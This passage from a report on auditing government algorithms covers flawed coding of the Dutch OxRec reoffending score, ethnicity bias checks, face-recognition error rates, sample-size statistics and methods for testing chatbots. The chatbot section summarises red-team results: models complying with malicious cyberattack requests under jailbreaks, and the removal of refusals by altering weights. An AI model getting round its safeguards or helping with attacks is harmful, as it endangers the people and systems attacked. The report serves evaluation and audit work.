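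These numbers are too small to support conclusions about Europe, and the participating countries use different definitions and measures. A country that requires bias audits might also enforce the requirement badly. Still, the finding that fewer countries require a test than have guidelines fits the Dutch results, where most organisations paid attention to privacy but few checked for bias.

Norway's audit office, which was not one of the 12, has carried out a performance audit of the use of AI in the country's central government. A performance audit examines whether the government is using its resources well and achieving its aims, so it can cover missed opportunities as well as risks. Carolin Prabhu of the audit office presented the work to the EUROSAI group in December 2024.

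### What good controls predict

None of these audits measured both the quality of an organisation's controls and its algorithm's error rate, so they cannot show how closely the two are related. The case for auditing controls rests on reasoning. An organisation that logs changes can find out which version of an algorithm made a bad decision, one that keeps back-ups can restore an earlier version, and one that monitors results should notice sooner when they get worse. The quality of an organisation's controls is therefore probably a better guide to how quickly it will find and correct mistakes than to how many it is making now.

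Two of the algorithms that passed in 2022 met the same framework, but only one had evidence of correct results. The driver testing office regularly checks samples of its algorithm's decisions, and the government told parliament that these checks had found no faults. The Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm compares files and alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be unlawful. When members of parliament asked how often the alerts were correct, the government answered that no figures existed, according to the Tweede Kamer. The algorithm might therefore be very accurate, or most of its alerts might concern honest people.

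This can happen because the framework sets no maximum error rate. Auditors ask whether an organisation uses performance measures and monitors the algorithm's output, but don't require a particular result. The benefits office in the first section could log every change, restrict access and monitor its system every month, and still have 60% of its flags fall on honest claimants. Controls can even preserve a mistake. If a programmer misreads the law when writing a decision tree, strict change management will keep the computer applying the wrong rule to everyone until somebody notices.

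An algorithm can also fail the audit and still give correct results. The pension algorithm failed mainly because of weaknesses in its IT controls, which are not evidence that it miscalculated anyone's pension. One serious weakness is enough to fail, so poor back-ups can lead to the same verdict as a lack of bias checks. The ratings for each element therefore give a better idea than the verdict of how worrying a failure is.

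The method is still worth using. It let the Court compare nine very different algorithms, and it revealed problems that a technical test could easily miss, such as a contract that left an agency unable to check its own software. It also gives organisations specific things to fix. The main improvement would be for auditors to ask for results wherever a control is supposed to produce them. If an agency says it monitors accuracy, the auditor should ask for the latest figures and recheck some of the cases, or collect a few figures if the agency has none. For the welfare alerts, the Court could have asked the municipalities to investigate a random sample of 200, enough to estimate the share of correct alerts to within about seven percentage points.

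## Testing an algorithm that makes or informs decisions about people

Investigating a random sample of welfare alerts would show how often the alerts are right, but not why some are wrong. The programmers may have built something different from what the designers intended. The model may work less well for the people it now scores than for others, or make more mistakes about one group than another. Officials may rely on it too much. An auditor can test for each of these problems separately. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security did much of this work for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, its audit of the probation service's risk scores. The fieldwork ran from January to October 2025, and the Inspectorate published the results on 12 February 2026.

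The probation service writes reports advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders, including how likely they are to reoffend. For every report, staff have had to fill in OxRec, a risk score developed at the University of Oxford, and they did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. OxRec uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, criminal record, drug misuse and income, to estimate the chance that somebody will commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one or two years. The result goes into the report that the court reads.

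### Comparing the code with the published formula

OxRec is simple enough to recalculate by hand. Each characteristic adds something to a score or takes something away. In the version for violent offences, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The developers derived these weights by Cox regression, a statistical method that turns the total into a probability like this:

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(score)

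Here *S* is the share of people with a score of zero who would not reoffend in the period. The software then labels the risk of any new offence as low if it is below 30%, medium if it is 30% to 50% and high if it is above 50%. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

Because the Oxford researchers had published their formulas and weights, the inspectors could compare them with the probation service's source code, design documents and record of software changes. They found three faults, all of them present since the service began using OxRec in 2018:

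- The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. This made prisoners' risk look too low and everyone else's too high.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there at all.
- In the formula for any new offence, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The second fault did no further harm only because the first cancelled it out. The software sent short-term prisoners to the formula for people outside prison, but because the two formulas were swapped, they were scored with the prisoners' formula. Repairing only the swap would therefore give short-term prisoners the wrong score. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the audit, reports that the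 service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other changes. It does not say whether these fixed the second fault. The Inspectorate recommended checking the software again after any change, which could catch such an error.

The third fault could change a label, though it looks trivial. If a drug user's correct risk was 51%, the lower weight would reduce it to about 49%, and the court would read "medium" instead of "high".

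The service could have caught the swap before launch by inventing a dozen people, calculating their scores by hand and comparing them with the software's. The Inspectorate found that the service's software tests were inadequate. An auditor who has the correct formula can run the same check with only query access. If the formula isn't published, the auditor needs the vendor's specification, and if no specification exists, nobody can tell whether the code is correct.

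### Simulating the effect of the faults

To estimate how much the faults mattered, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it.

| Share of combinations | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
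| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Estimated risk too low, whatever the category | 75% | 58% |

The percentage was never exactly right, although the error was sometimes too small to see. In the estimates for any new offence, underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and overestimates 6.2, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent offences averaged about one point because the two swapped formulas differ less for those offences.

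The software therefore put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. These percentages count every combination equally, whether it describes thousands of clients or nobody. Half of the combinations describe women, for example, although most offenders are men. The true number of wrong labels a year could therefore be much higher or lower than 9,000, which is roughly 21% of 43,500. Many people have misread the percentages as shares of real cases. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), for example, reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time".

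The benchmark is also debatable. The Inspectorate compared the service's software with the complete Oxford model, which has two more variables, severe mental illness and migration background. The service had deliberately left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity, contrary to the Dutch constitution. Even a lawful version of OxRec with no programming faults would therefore disagree with this benchmark in some cases. The published figures don't separate the effects of the programming faults from those of the missing variables.

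The simulation was still a sensible first step, because it required no personal data and covered rare combinations that a sample of files would probably miss. The next step would be to run real clients' answers through the correct formula. Many of those answers should still exist, because the Inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained the model on data it had collected since 2018. This would produce an actual count of wrong labels and a list of the people who received them. The count would still leave out the effect of severe mental illness, which the software had no field for.

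### Checking whom the model was tested on

The developers trained OxRec on data from 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service uses it on prisoners, but also on offenders outside prison and on unconvicted suspects.

Before the launch, the service asked the developers to validate the model on Dutch data, which was more than it did for its other risk scores. The developers used records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012 and found that the model greatly overestimated their risk. They then recalibrated the model, lowering everyone's predicted risk in the same way so that the average prediction matched the average outcome. Recalibration corrects the general level of the scores but not their ranking, so if the model wrongly ranked one person above another before, it would still do so afterwards.

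The usual measure of how well a model ranks people by risk is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the Inspectorate classes as a drop from "reasonable" to "limited".

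Different definitions may explain part of the drop. In the Swedish data, people had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children. Its definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 characteristics, but it still uses the weights that were fitted to the Swedish definitions.

The two missing variables cause errors of their own. The software scores everyone as if they had no severe mental illness such as psychosis, so it underestimates the risk of those who do. For migration background, it gives each person 30.75% of the weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. This is wrong for every individual, since each person either has a migration background or doesn't, although it is a reasonable way to estimate the average risk of a large group. It is better to retrain the model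 without the variable, because removing one weight changes what all the others should be.

Another problem is that the validation tested the published model, whereas staff then spent more than seven years using software with the formulas swapped. The AUC of 0.68 therefore does not show how well their version worked. Auditors should check that a validation study covers the version in use as well as the right population.

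The inspectors also examined three scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. They found no faults in the code. But the service had no evidence that anyone had validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders, and the Dutch study of STATIC-99R used data from 1995 to 2002. That study did not check whether the "high risk" label was accurate.

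The labels are confusing. On STATIC-99R, "high" begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while on OxRec it begins at 50% for any new offence. A 25% risk would be "high" on STATIC-99R but "low" on OxRec. The scores predict different kinds of offence, so different boundaries may be reasonable, but for STATIC-99R staff see only the label, not the percentage.

### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec no longer uses migration background, but it may still discriminate because it uses a neighbourhood score and a person's income level. Either can act as a proxy, a variable that partly reveals another. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that OxRec includes no questions about ethnicity, and the minister replied that the score measures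 socio-economic status. Neither explained why a measure of socio-economic status could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, an organisation may use them only if, among other things, they make the predictions substantially better, no reasonable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had not compared OxRec with a version without them. It defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes a person's estimated risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate argued that if the score makes so little difference, it probably doesn't improve the predictions much either, so it is hard to justify.

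The Inspectorate concluded that the current use of the two variables is prohibited. The government is more cautious. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), written parliamentary questions and answers, the state secretary for justice said that the service would remove variables only if they led to an unjustified distinction, and agreed that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic. She is right that a correlation with ethnicity does not by itself make a variable unlawful. But the service has to justify the distinction, and five years after Van Dijck's warning it had not tried to measure the problem.

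The service had also not done a data protection impact assessment for any of the four scores, although EU law requires one for this kind of profiling. It had assessed the advice process as a whole, but that document did not mention algorithms. If the service had done a proper assessment, somebody might have had to ask about the neighbourhood score earlier.

The Inspectorate identified a risk of discrimination but did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores or were scored incorrectly more often. An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group to measure this, but agencies often don't have this data, sometimes because privacy law discourages them from collecting it.

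### Measuring discrimination without holding ethnicity data

An audit of the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, worked around this problem. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to help choose which of them to check for fraud. The profile used three factors, which were type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents received higher scores. The profile did not include ethnicity, and DUO did not record students' ethnicity.

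The national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, knows where residents and their parents were born. It combined this information with DUO's data on more than 250,000 students. It supplied only totals for each group, so neither DUO nor its outside auditor, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, learned any individual student's origin. Students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores more often than students of Dutch origin, and DUO had selected them for checks more often.

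The DUO profile's specification caused the disparity, so checking the code against the specification would not have revealed it. Unlike with OxRec, there was no known programming fault behind the result. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

Group totals can show that DUO checked one group more often, but not whether that group cheated more often. Finding that out would require checks on randomly chosen students. The statistics office also has to withhold or round very small numbers so that nobody can identify a student. Country of birth only approximates ethnicity, since somebody whose grandparents migrated counts as of Dutch origin. If discrimination depends on a surname or skin colour, these figures will miss part of it.

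The same method would suit OxRec well. The probation service could send its scores to the statistics office, which could add migration background and later convictions and return the false positive rate for each group. The service could repeat the comparison without the neighbourhood and income variables to show how much accuracy those variables add and how much they widen the gap between groups. Most of the argument between the two sides since 2020 has been about these two effects. As with COMPAS, though, the conviction records may partly reflect policing.

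Some auditors guess ethnicity from names or postcodes instead. This is quicker, but it puts some people in the wrong group, which tends to hide part of any real difference between groups. Using postcodes would be a particular problem for OxRec, because the auditor would be testing a neighbourhood score against another neighbourhood measure. Asking a sample of people to state their ethnicity avoids guessing, although those who distrust the agency most may refuse to answer.

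### Testing face recognition in a laboratory

For some systems, an auditor can build a test in which the right answer and each person's demographic group are already known. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's public measurement institute, did this for the face recognition software that police use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns custody photographs of people who look similar.

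The laboratory measured how often the software returned somebody when the person in the picture was not in the collection at all, so that any match was bound to be wrong. At one of the lower settings for how alike two faces must be, the results, which the Home Office published in December 2025, were:

| Person in the picture | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
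| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and black women accounted for nearly all of the figure for black people. An auditor who tested by ethnicity and by sex, but never by both together, would have missed the even more important difference between black women and black men.

The gap depends heavily on the setting. Police chiefs had already raised the required similarity in response to the laboratory's findings, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were losing leads. According to police documents reported by the Guardian in December 2025, the stricter setting cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the forces had reason to object. But under the setting they preferred, the burden of false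 matches fell mostly on Asian people and black women. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing.

A laboratory test cannot show what happened to anyone. Officers are supposed to treat a match as a lead and check it, and the test does not measure how well they do so. The pictures that police submit may be darker or blurrier than those in the test, and the people they search for are not a balanced sample of the population. The auditor would need records of real searches to find out how many innocent people the police investigated.

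### How many people a test needs

"No statistically significant bias" can mean that two groups have nearly the same error rate, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The auditor should work out beforehand how large a sample the test needs.

Suppose an auditor wants to compare false positive rates in the benefits office, and the true rates are 10% for one group and 12% for the other. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The auditor also wants an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting the difference if it is real. For groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

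*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these figures,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

These 3,800 must all be people whom the system should not flag. If 10% of claims are wrongful, the auditor has to sample about 4,300 claims from each group to find that many rightful ones. Somebody then has to investigate all 8,600 claims, including those the system did not flag, to establish which are rightful.

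A larger gap takes far fewer people to detect, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the gap. About 200 people per group are enough to tell 10% from 20%. A couple of hundred searches per group would also very probably reveal a gap like the one between black and white people in the NPL's test.

Comparing recall between groups takes a larger sample when the predicted property is rare. To tell a recall of 60% from one of 55%, the auditor needs about 1,500 wrongful claims per group. If 10% of claims are wrongful, the auditor has to investigate about 15,000 claims in each group.

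A larger sample from the majority group can make up for a small minority group only up to a point. If the group with the 12% rate has only 2,500 people who should not be flagged, the auditor needs about 10,300 such people from the other group to reach the same power. If it has fewer than about 2,070, no number from the other group will be enough. A small town may therefore be unable to run this test alone, but it could combine its data with data from other towns that use the same software.

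With 1,000 people in each group, an audit would miss the difference between 10% and 12% about 70% of the time. If the audit observed exactly those rates, its report should give the range of plausible differences, from 0.7 percentage points lower in the second group to 4.7 points higher. This range would show a legislator that the second group may be considerably worse off, which a report of "no significant difference" would hide.

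The probation service could test for fairly small differences between groups without investigating anybody, because it uses OxRec 43,500 times a year and official records show later convictions. It lacks only the data on group membership, which the statistics office could supply.

### Studying what staff do with the score

A wrong score does less harm if officials notice the error. The probation service maintains that OxRec is only a "mirror" for the judgement of its staff, who may depart from the score if they give reasons. The inspectors tested this claim using interviews, usage data, training materials and the design of the software.

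In 2023 and 2024, the final judgement of staff matched OxRec's category 78% of the time, and 82.1% of the time for the sexual offence scores. These percentages are hard to interpret because staff may be copying the software, or they may reach the same conclusion independently, since both consider the person's criminal record. Earlier research by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam found that OxRec and the criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement. For violent offences, OxRec had the most influence, although the researchers did not consider it decisive.

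A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that staff who considered a person medium-risk when OxRec gave a low score could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the boundary and adjust their judgement accordingly. This was poor advice because the model's ability to tell reoffenders from others was "limited" and its errors often exceeded a point or two.

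The software also displayed OxRec's answer immediately before asking for a final judgement, and copied the answer into the report automatically. The Inspectorate warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Staff could not see which characteristics had raised a person's score, so they had little chance of noticing errors. Of the five employees the inspectors interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own view, or that it saved them some thinking. Others said that they still had to justify their estimate in full and could disagree with the score. Five people are too few to show how common either attitude is.

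The evidence would be much better if staff recorded their own estimate before seeing the score and their final judgement afterwards. The difference would show how often OxRec changed someone's mind, and in which direction. Planting errors in training cases, as in the benefits-office trial, would test whether staff notice wrong scores.

### The effect on sentences, and the pause

The Inspectorate did not examine how OxRec affected the service's advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec result, all about general reoffending, but only some Dutch judgments are public. Courts also weigh the seriousness of the offence and other factors, so a wrong label may not have changed the sentence.

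The government says that nobody can now find out. According to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), another set of parliamentary answers, advice always rests on a human judgement, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Although an employee's reasoning cannot be reconstructed, the service could still recalculate the scores for which it has the data, identify the people who were put in the wrong category, and check whether the advice about them relied on that category. It could begin with people who are still in prison or under supervision.

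When Coenradie asked whether anyone had demonstrably received too heavy a sentence because of an algorithm, the state secretary said that no such case was known. This is weak reassurance, since nobody has looked for one. DutchNews.nl reports that Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation organisation, told Dutch television she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

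In July 2025 the inspectors had told the service about their first findings and warned it of the risks of continuing to use OxRec. In the final report they considered it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible, or to pause the tool if repairs would take long. The service said that stopping would seriously harm its work. It paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times in the seven months after the inspectors' warning, although the swap had been repaired for part of that time. The state secretary told Struijs that the service could not have paused OxRec earlier because it first had to agree new working methods with its staff.

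During the pause, staff assess the risk of reoffending with their structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. The service still uses the three sexual offence scores. It has commissioned the missing privacy assessment for OxRec and promised a full check of the software before any restart. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wants to resume using OxRec once the improvements are complete, because it expects the tool to make advice more consistent and efficient.

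The government expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether staff have started using OxRec again. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry lists the tool as "In use", but the entry was last changed on 15 December 2025, two months before the pause. Its field for an impact assessment is empty.

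## Testing chatbots and general-purpose models with automated questions

OxRec uses 13 characteristics, so the Dutch inspectors could try every possible combination of answers. But a chatbot accepts any sentence in any language, so nobody can list all the inputs. Often there is no single correct output either, since two good answers to a tax question may share few words. The answer may also change when the same question is repeated, because language models usually generate each word partly at random. An auditor therefore has to ask a sample of questions, decide what counts as a bad answer, and estimate how often bad answers occur. Software normally sends the questions, because a useful sample runs to hundreds or thousands.

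### Deciding what counts as a failure

In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four well-known chatbots as voting aids. Its testers invented voters and asked each chatbot which three parties suited them best, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The authority compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting aids that do not use AI. Euronews (2025) reports 200 invented voters for each party, but Al Jazeera gives a total of 1,500, which does not fit that figure.

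If each party has the same number of matching voters, an accurate chatbot should put each party first about equally often. But the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour, came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one chatbot, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats. The test shows that the chatbots matched voters badly, but it doesn't explain why. They may have favoured the parties that appeared most often in their training text.

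Euronews reports that the authority wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they already refuse to help people make improvised weapons. If refusal became the criterion, the auditor could count refusals in the next test instead of inventing voters. The auditor would also need a second set of questions that the chatbot should still answer, such as what a party's tax policy is. China's test standard uses a similar pair of question sets.

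The choice of criterion can also decide whether a model looks safe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national measurement laboratory NIST, evaluates Chinese models after their release. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of 10 tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose. An auditor who had run only the first test might have reported that the safeguards worked well.

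### Writing the questions

Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private. Private questions are therefore worth the effort, but outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. An auditor could publish a random sample of the questions immediately and the rest when a new set replaces them.

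Small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect the results. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used an instruction from Z.ai that told the model how to set out its answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Taxpayers don't type a developer's recommended instructions, so a test of a public service should use several ordinary phrasings of each question, preferably taken from real enquiries.

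The language of the questions can affect the results even more. In November 2025, CAISI tested how often answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Testers also tend to ask about subjects they already suspect. In *Guided Intelligence*, a study of models linked to China, Colville, Yang and colleagues report that after DeepSeek's chatbot became famous in early 2025, most tests covered notoriously censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The model predictably refused to answer. Developers then released versions with the refusals removed, but these still steered readers towards official views. Earlier research by the same group, the China Media Project, had found steering on public art,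 religion and superstition, which few testers would think to include. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of steering. Their study is qualitative, so it shows that steering occurs but not how often. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for the study but did not run it.

Testers can avoid relying on their own suspicions by taking their questions from a large outside source. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by researchers in Taiwan, used 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news. The researchers put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. But someone still has to choose the news, and some of these researchers work at a military university with an obvious interest in the subject.

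### Repeating each question

Because a model's answers vary, asking each question only once can miss a behaviour that occurs only sometimes. In July 2026 the British and American institutes had another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the true rate is one in 10, a test with a single attempt would miss the ability nine times out of 10.

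The auditor should report the share of bad answers to each question as well as the overall average. A chatbot that gets every question about filing deadlines wrong 5% of the time has a different problem from one that always gets the same 5% of those questions wrong. The second problem is easier to fix, and it affects the same kind of taxpayer every time.

### Scoring the answers

Scoring is easy if the answer is a party's name. For free text, people can grade each answer against written rules, but this becomes expensive with thousands of answers, so many testers use a second language model as the grader. CAISI did this when testing GLM-5.2's safeguards, recording whether each answer fully complied with a harmful request and how many of the relevant details it contained.

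Measuring detail as well as compliance was useful because a model can comply without helping much. Testers often try a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. With GLM-5.2, the most effective jailbreak for cyberattack requests tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in the answers. In the biology test, CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer that was completely wrong would have scored as badly as a correct and dangerous one.

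A grading model makes mistakes, and these can easily be as common as the failures it is looking for. Suppose it flags 60 of 1,000 answers as bad. The auditor has people grade a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the unflagged ones, without showing them the model's verdicts. They find that the grader has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. The true share of bad answers is then approximately

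(flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 3.9%

The grader flagged 60 answers as bad, but 29 of them were good. It also missed 8 bad answers, so the actual number of bad answers is about 39. If the grader makes more mistakes about one chatbot's style than another's, it can also rank the two in the wrong order. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 doesn't say how often its graders agreed with people, so readers cannot correct its results for grader errors.

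Two people should grade some of the same answers independently. If they often disagree, the criterion is probably too vague, and using a grading model won't fix that.

### The product and the model underneath

Companies add hidden instructions, filters and often a web search to the model behind a chatbot, and any of these can change the answer. Testers who send thousands of questions usually use an API, a connection for other software, which may leave out some of these additions. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studied chatbots during German state elections, could reach the Google and OpenAI models only through an API, and warned that its results might give limited insight into what ordinary users see. Similarly, readers can be confident that the Dutch voting figures apply to the apps on voters' phones only if the authority tested those apps.

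The Canadian auditors tested Charlie directly, asking it two questions each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie was a rule-based chatbot, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so it did not compose new text as a language model does. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada noted that Charlie's answers were brief and gave little context.

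The result is realistic but difficult to use in further work, because the auditors' account of the test does not give the questions or name the other AI tools. The gap between those tools' five correct answers and Charlie's two is also weak evidence that they were more accurate. If both had the same chance of answering each question correctly, about 58%, a gap of three or more questions out of six would still occur about one time in seven.

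The generative chatbot that replaced Charlie needs a much larger test. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's briefing *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000. An auditor would need about 385 questions, chosen at random from those people actually ask, to check the agency's figure of about 90% accuracy to within three percentage points.

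CAISI took the opposite approach with GLM-5.2, downloading the weights and running them on its own servers without using Z.ai's service. It warned that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI says it did the same with one published score in its April 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

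For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that the public gets and the Chinese models without any added filters. The unfiltered setup matches what a company would get by downloading a Chinese model and running it itself. The company could also alter the model's weights to remove its own refusals. The results are less relevant to people who use Z.ai's app, which may have its own filters.

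Some researchers deliberately test chatbots without web search. For University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), chatbots responded to statements from Danish voting aids in February and March 2026 using only their training data. The researchers found that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties and were unsuitable for election advice. Excluding web search makes such a test easier to repeat, because the web changes daily, but less like how a voter would use a chatbot.

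### Accuracy, safety or political acceptability

| Test | What the testers examined | Who chose the questions | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian tax chatbot, 2025 | The product on the agency's website | National auditors | Accuracy |
| Dutch voting advice, 2025 | Four chatbots | Data protection authority | Match between voters and parties |
| DeepSeek, political questions, 2025 | Released models | US government centre | Agreement with Chinese official narratives |
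| Danish voting advice, 2026 | Models without web search | University researchers, using voting-aid statements | Political leaning |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | Downloaded weights | US government centre, partly from public question sets | Ability, security and refusal of harmful requests |

The Canadian test is the least open to political dispute, because the answers can be checked against tax law. Voting advice has no official answer key, but some mistakes are clear. Dutch parliamentary answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026) cite a February 2026 news report that a voting aid had recommended parties that were not standing. The responding minister considered AI voting aids' answers unreliable even when the developer had given the model very strict instructions. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a company blog post, reports that the data protection authority ran another test before the 2026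 municipal elections and found that chatbots often ignored local parties. An auditor can check for both faults using the list of candidates, without judging which party suits a voter.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek combined several kinds of test, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. In its safety results, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models, a difference that people of most political views would count as a fault in DeepSeek's model.

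In the political test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. DeepSeek V3.1's rate is higher in both languages, but the gap in English is well below fourfold.

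CAISI defined its later score for Kimi K2 Thinking as the share of party talking points that the model agrees with. Repeating a false narrative is an error, but a talking point may be partly true or a matter of opinion. CAISI also calls this score a measure of censorship, although agreeing with the party and refusing to discuss it are different behaviours. An auditor should count false statements, one-sided answers and refusals separately.

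The American government chose the questions and had a stake in the answers. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded from the DeepSeek results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American officials had already been testing Chinese models with a standard set of political questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks. Questions about China alone cannot show whether an American model favours the US government's positions.

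None of this makes CAISI's measurements wrong. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI uses a restrained tone, describes the model as probably the most capable with downloadable weights at its release, and includes no political questions. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the tests that use public questions. The political part would improve if people from several countries wrote the questions and if it included matching questions about other governments.

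### Reporting the uncertainty and the version

Readers who see scores without margins of error may rank models that the test cannot separate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, each with a standard error of 2.0 points. That difference is too small to show which model is better. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of about four points. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

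The report should also give the exact version of the model, the date, the language, the settings, any instructions that the testers added, and any changes to the questions since earlier evaluations. CAISI enlarged its set of political questions between its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, so it warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores. It also ran two older DeepSeek models on the new questions, which gave readers a fair comparison.

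### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an auditor puts 300 independent questions to a chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

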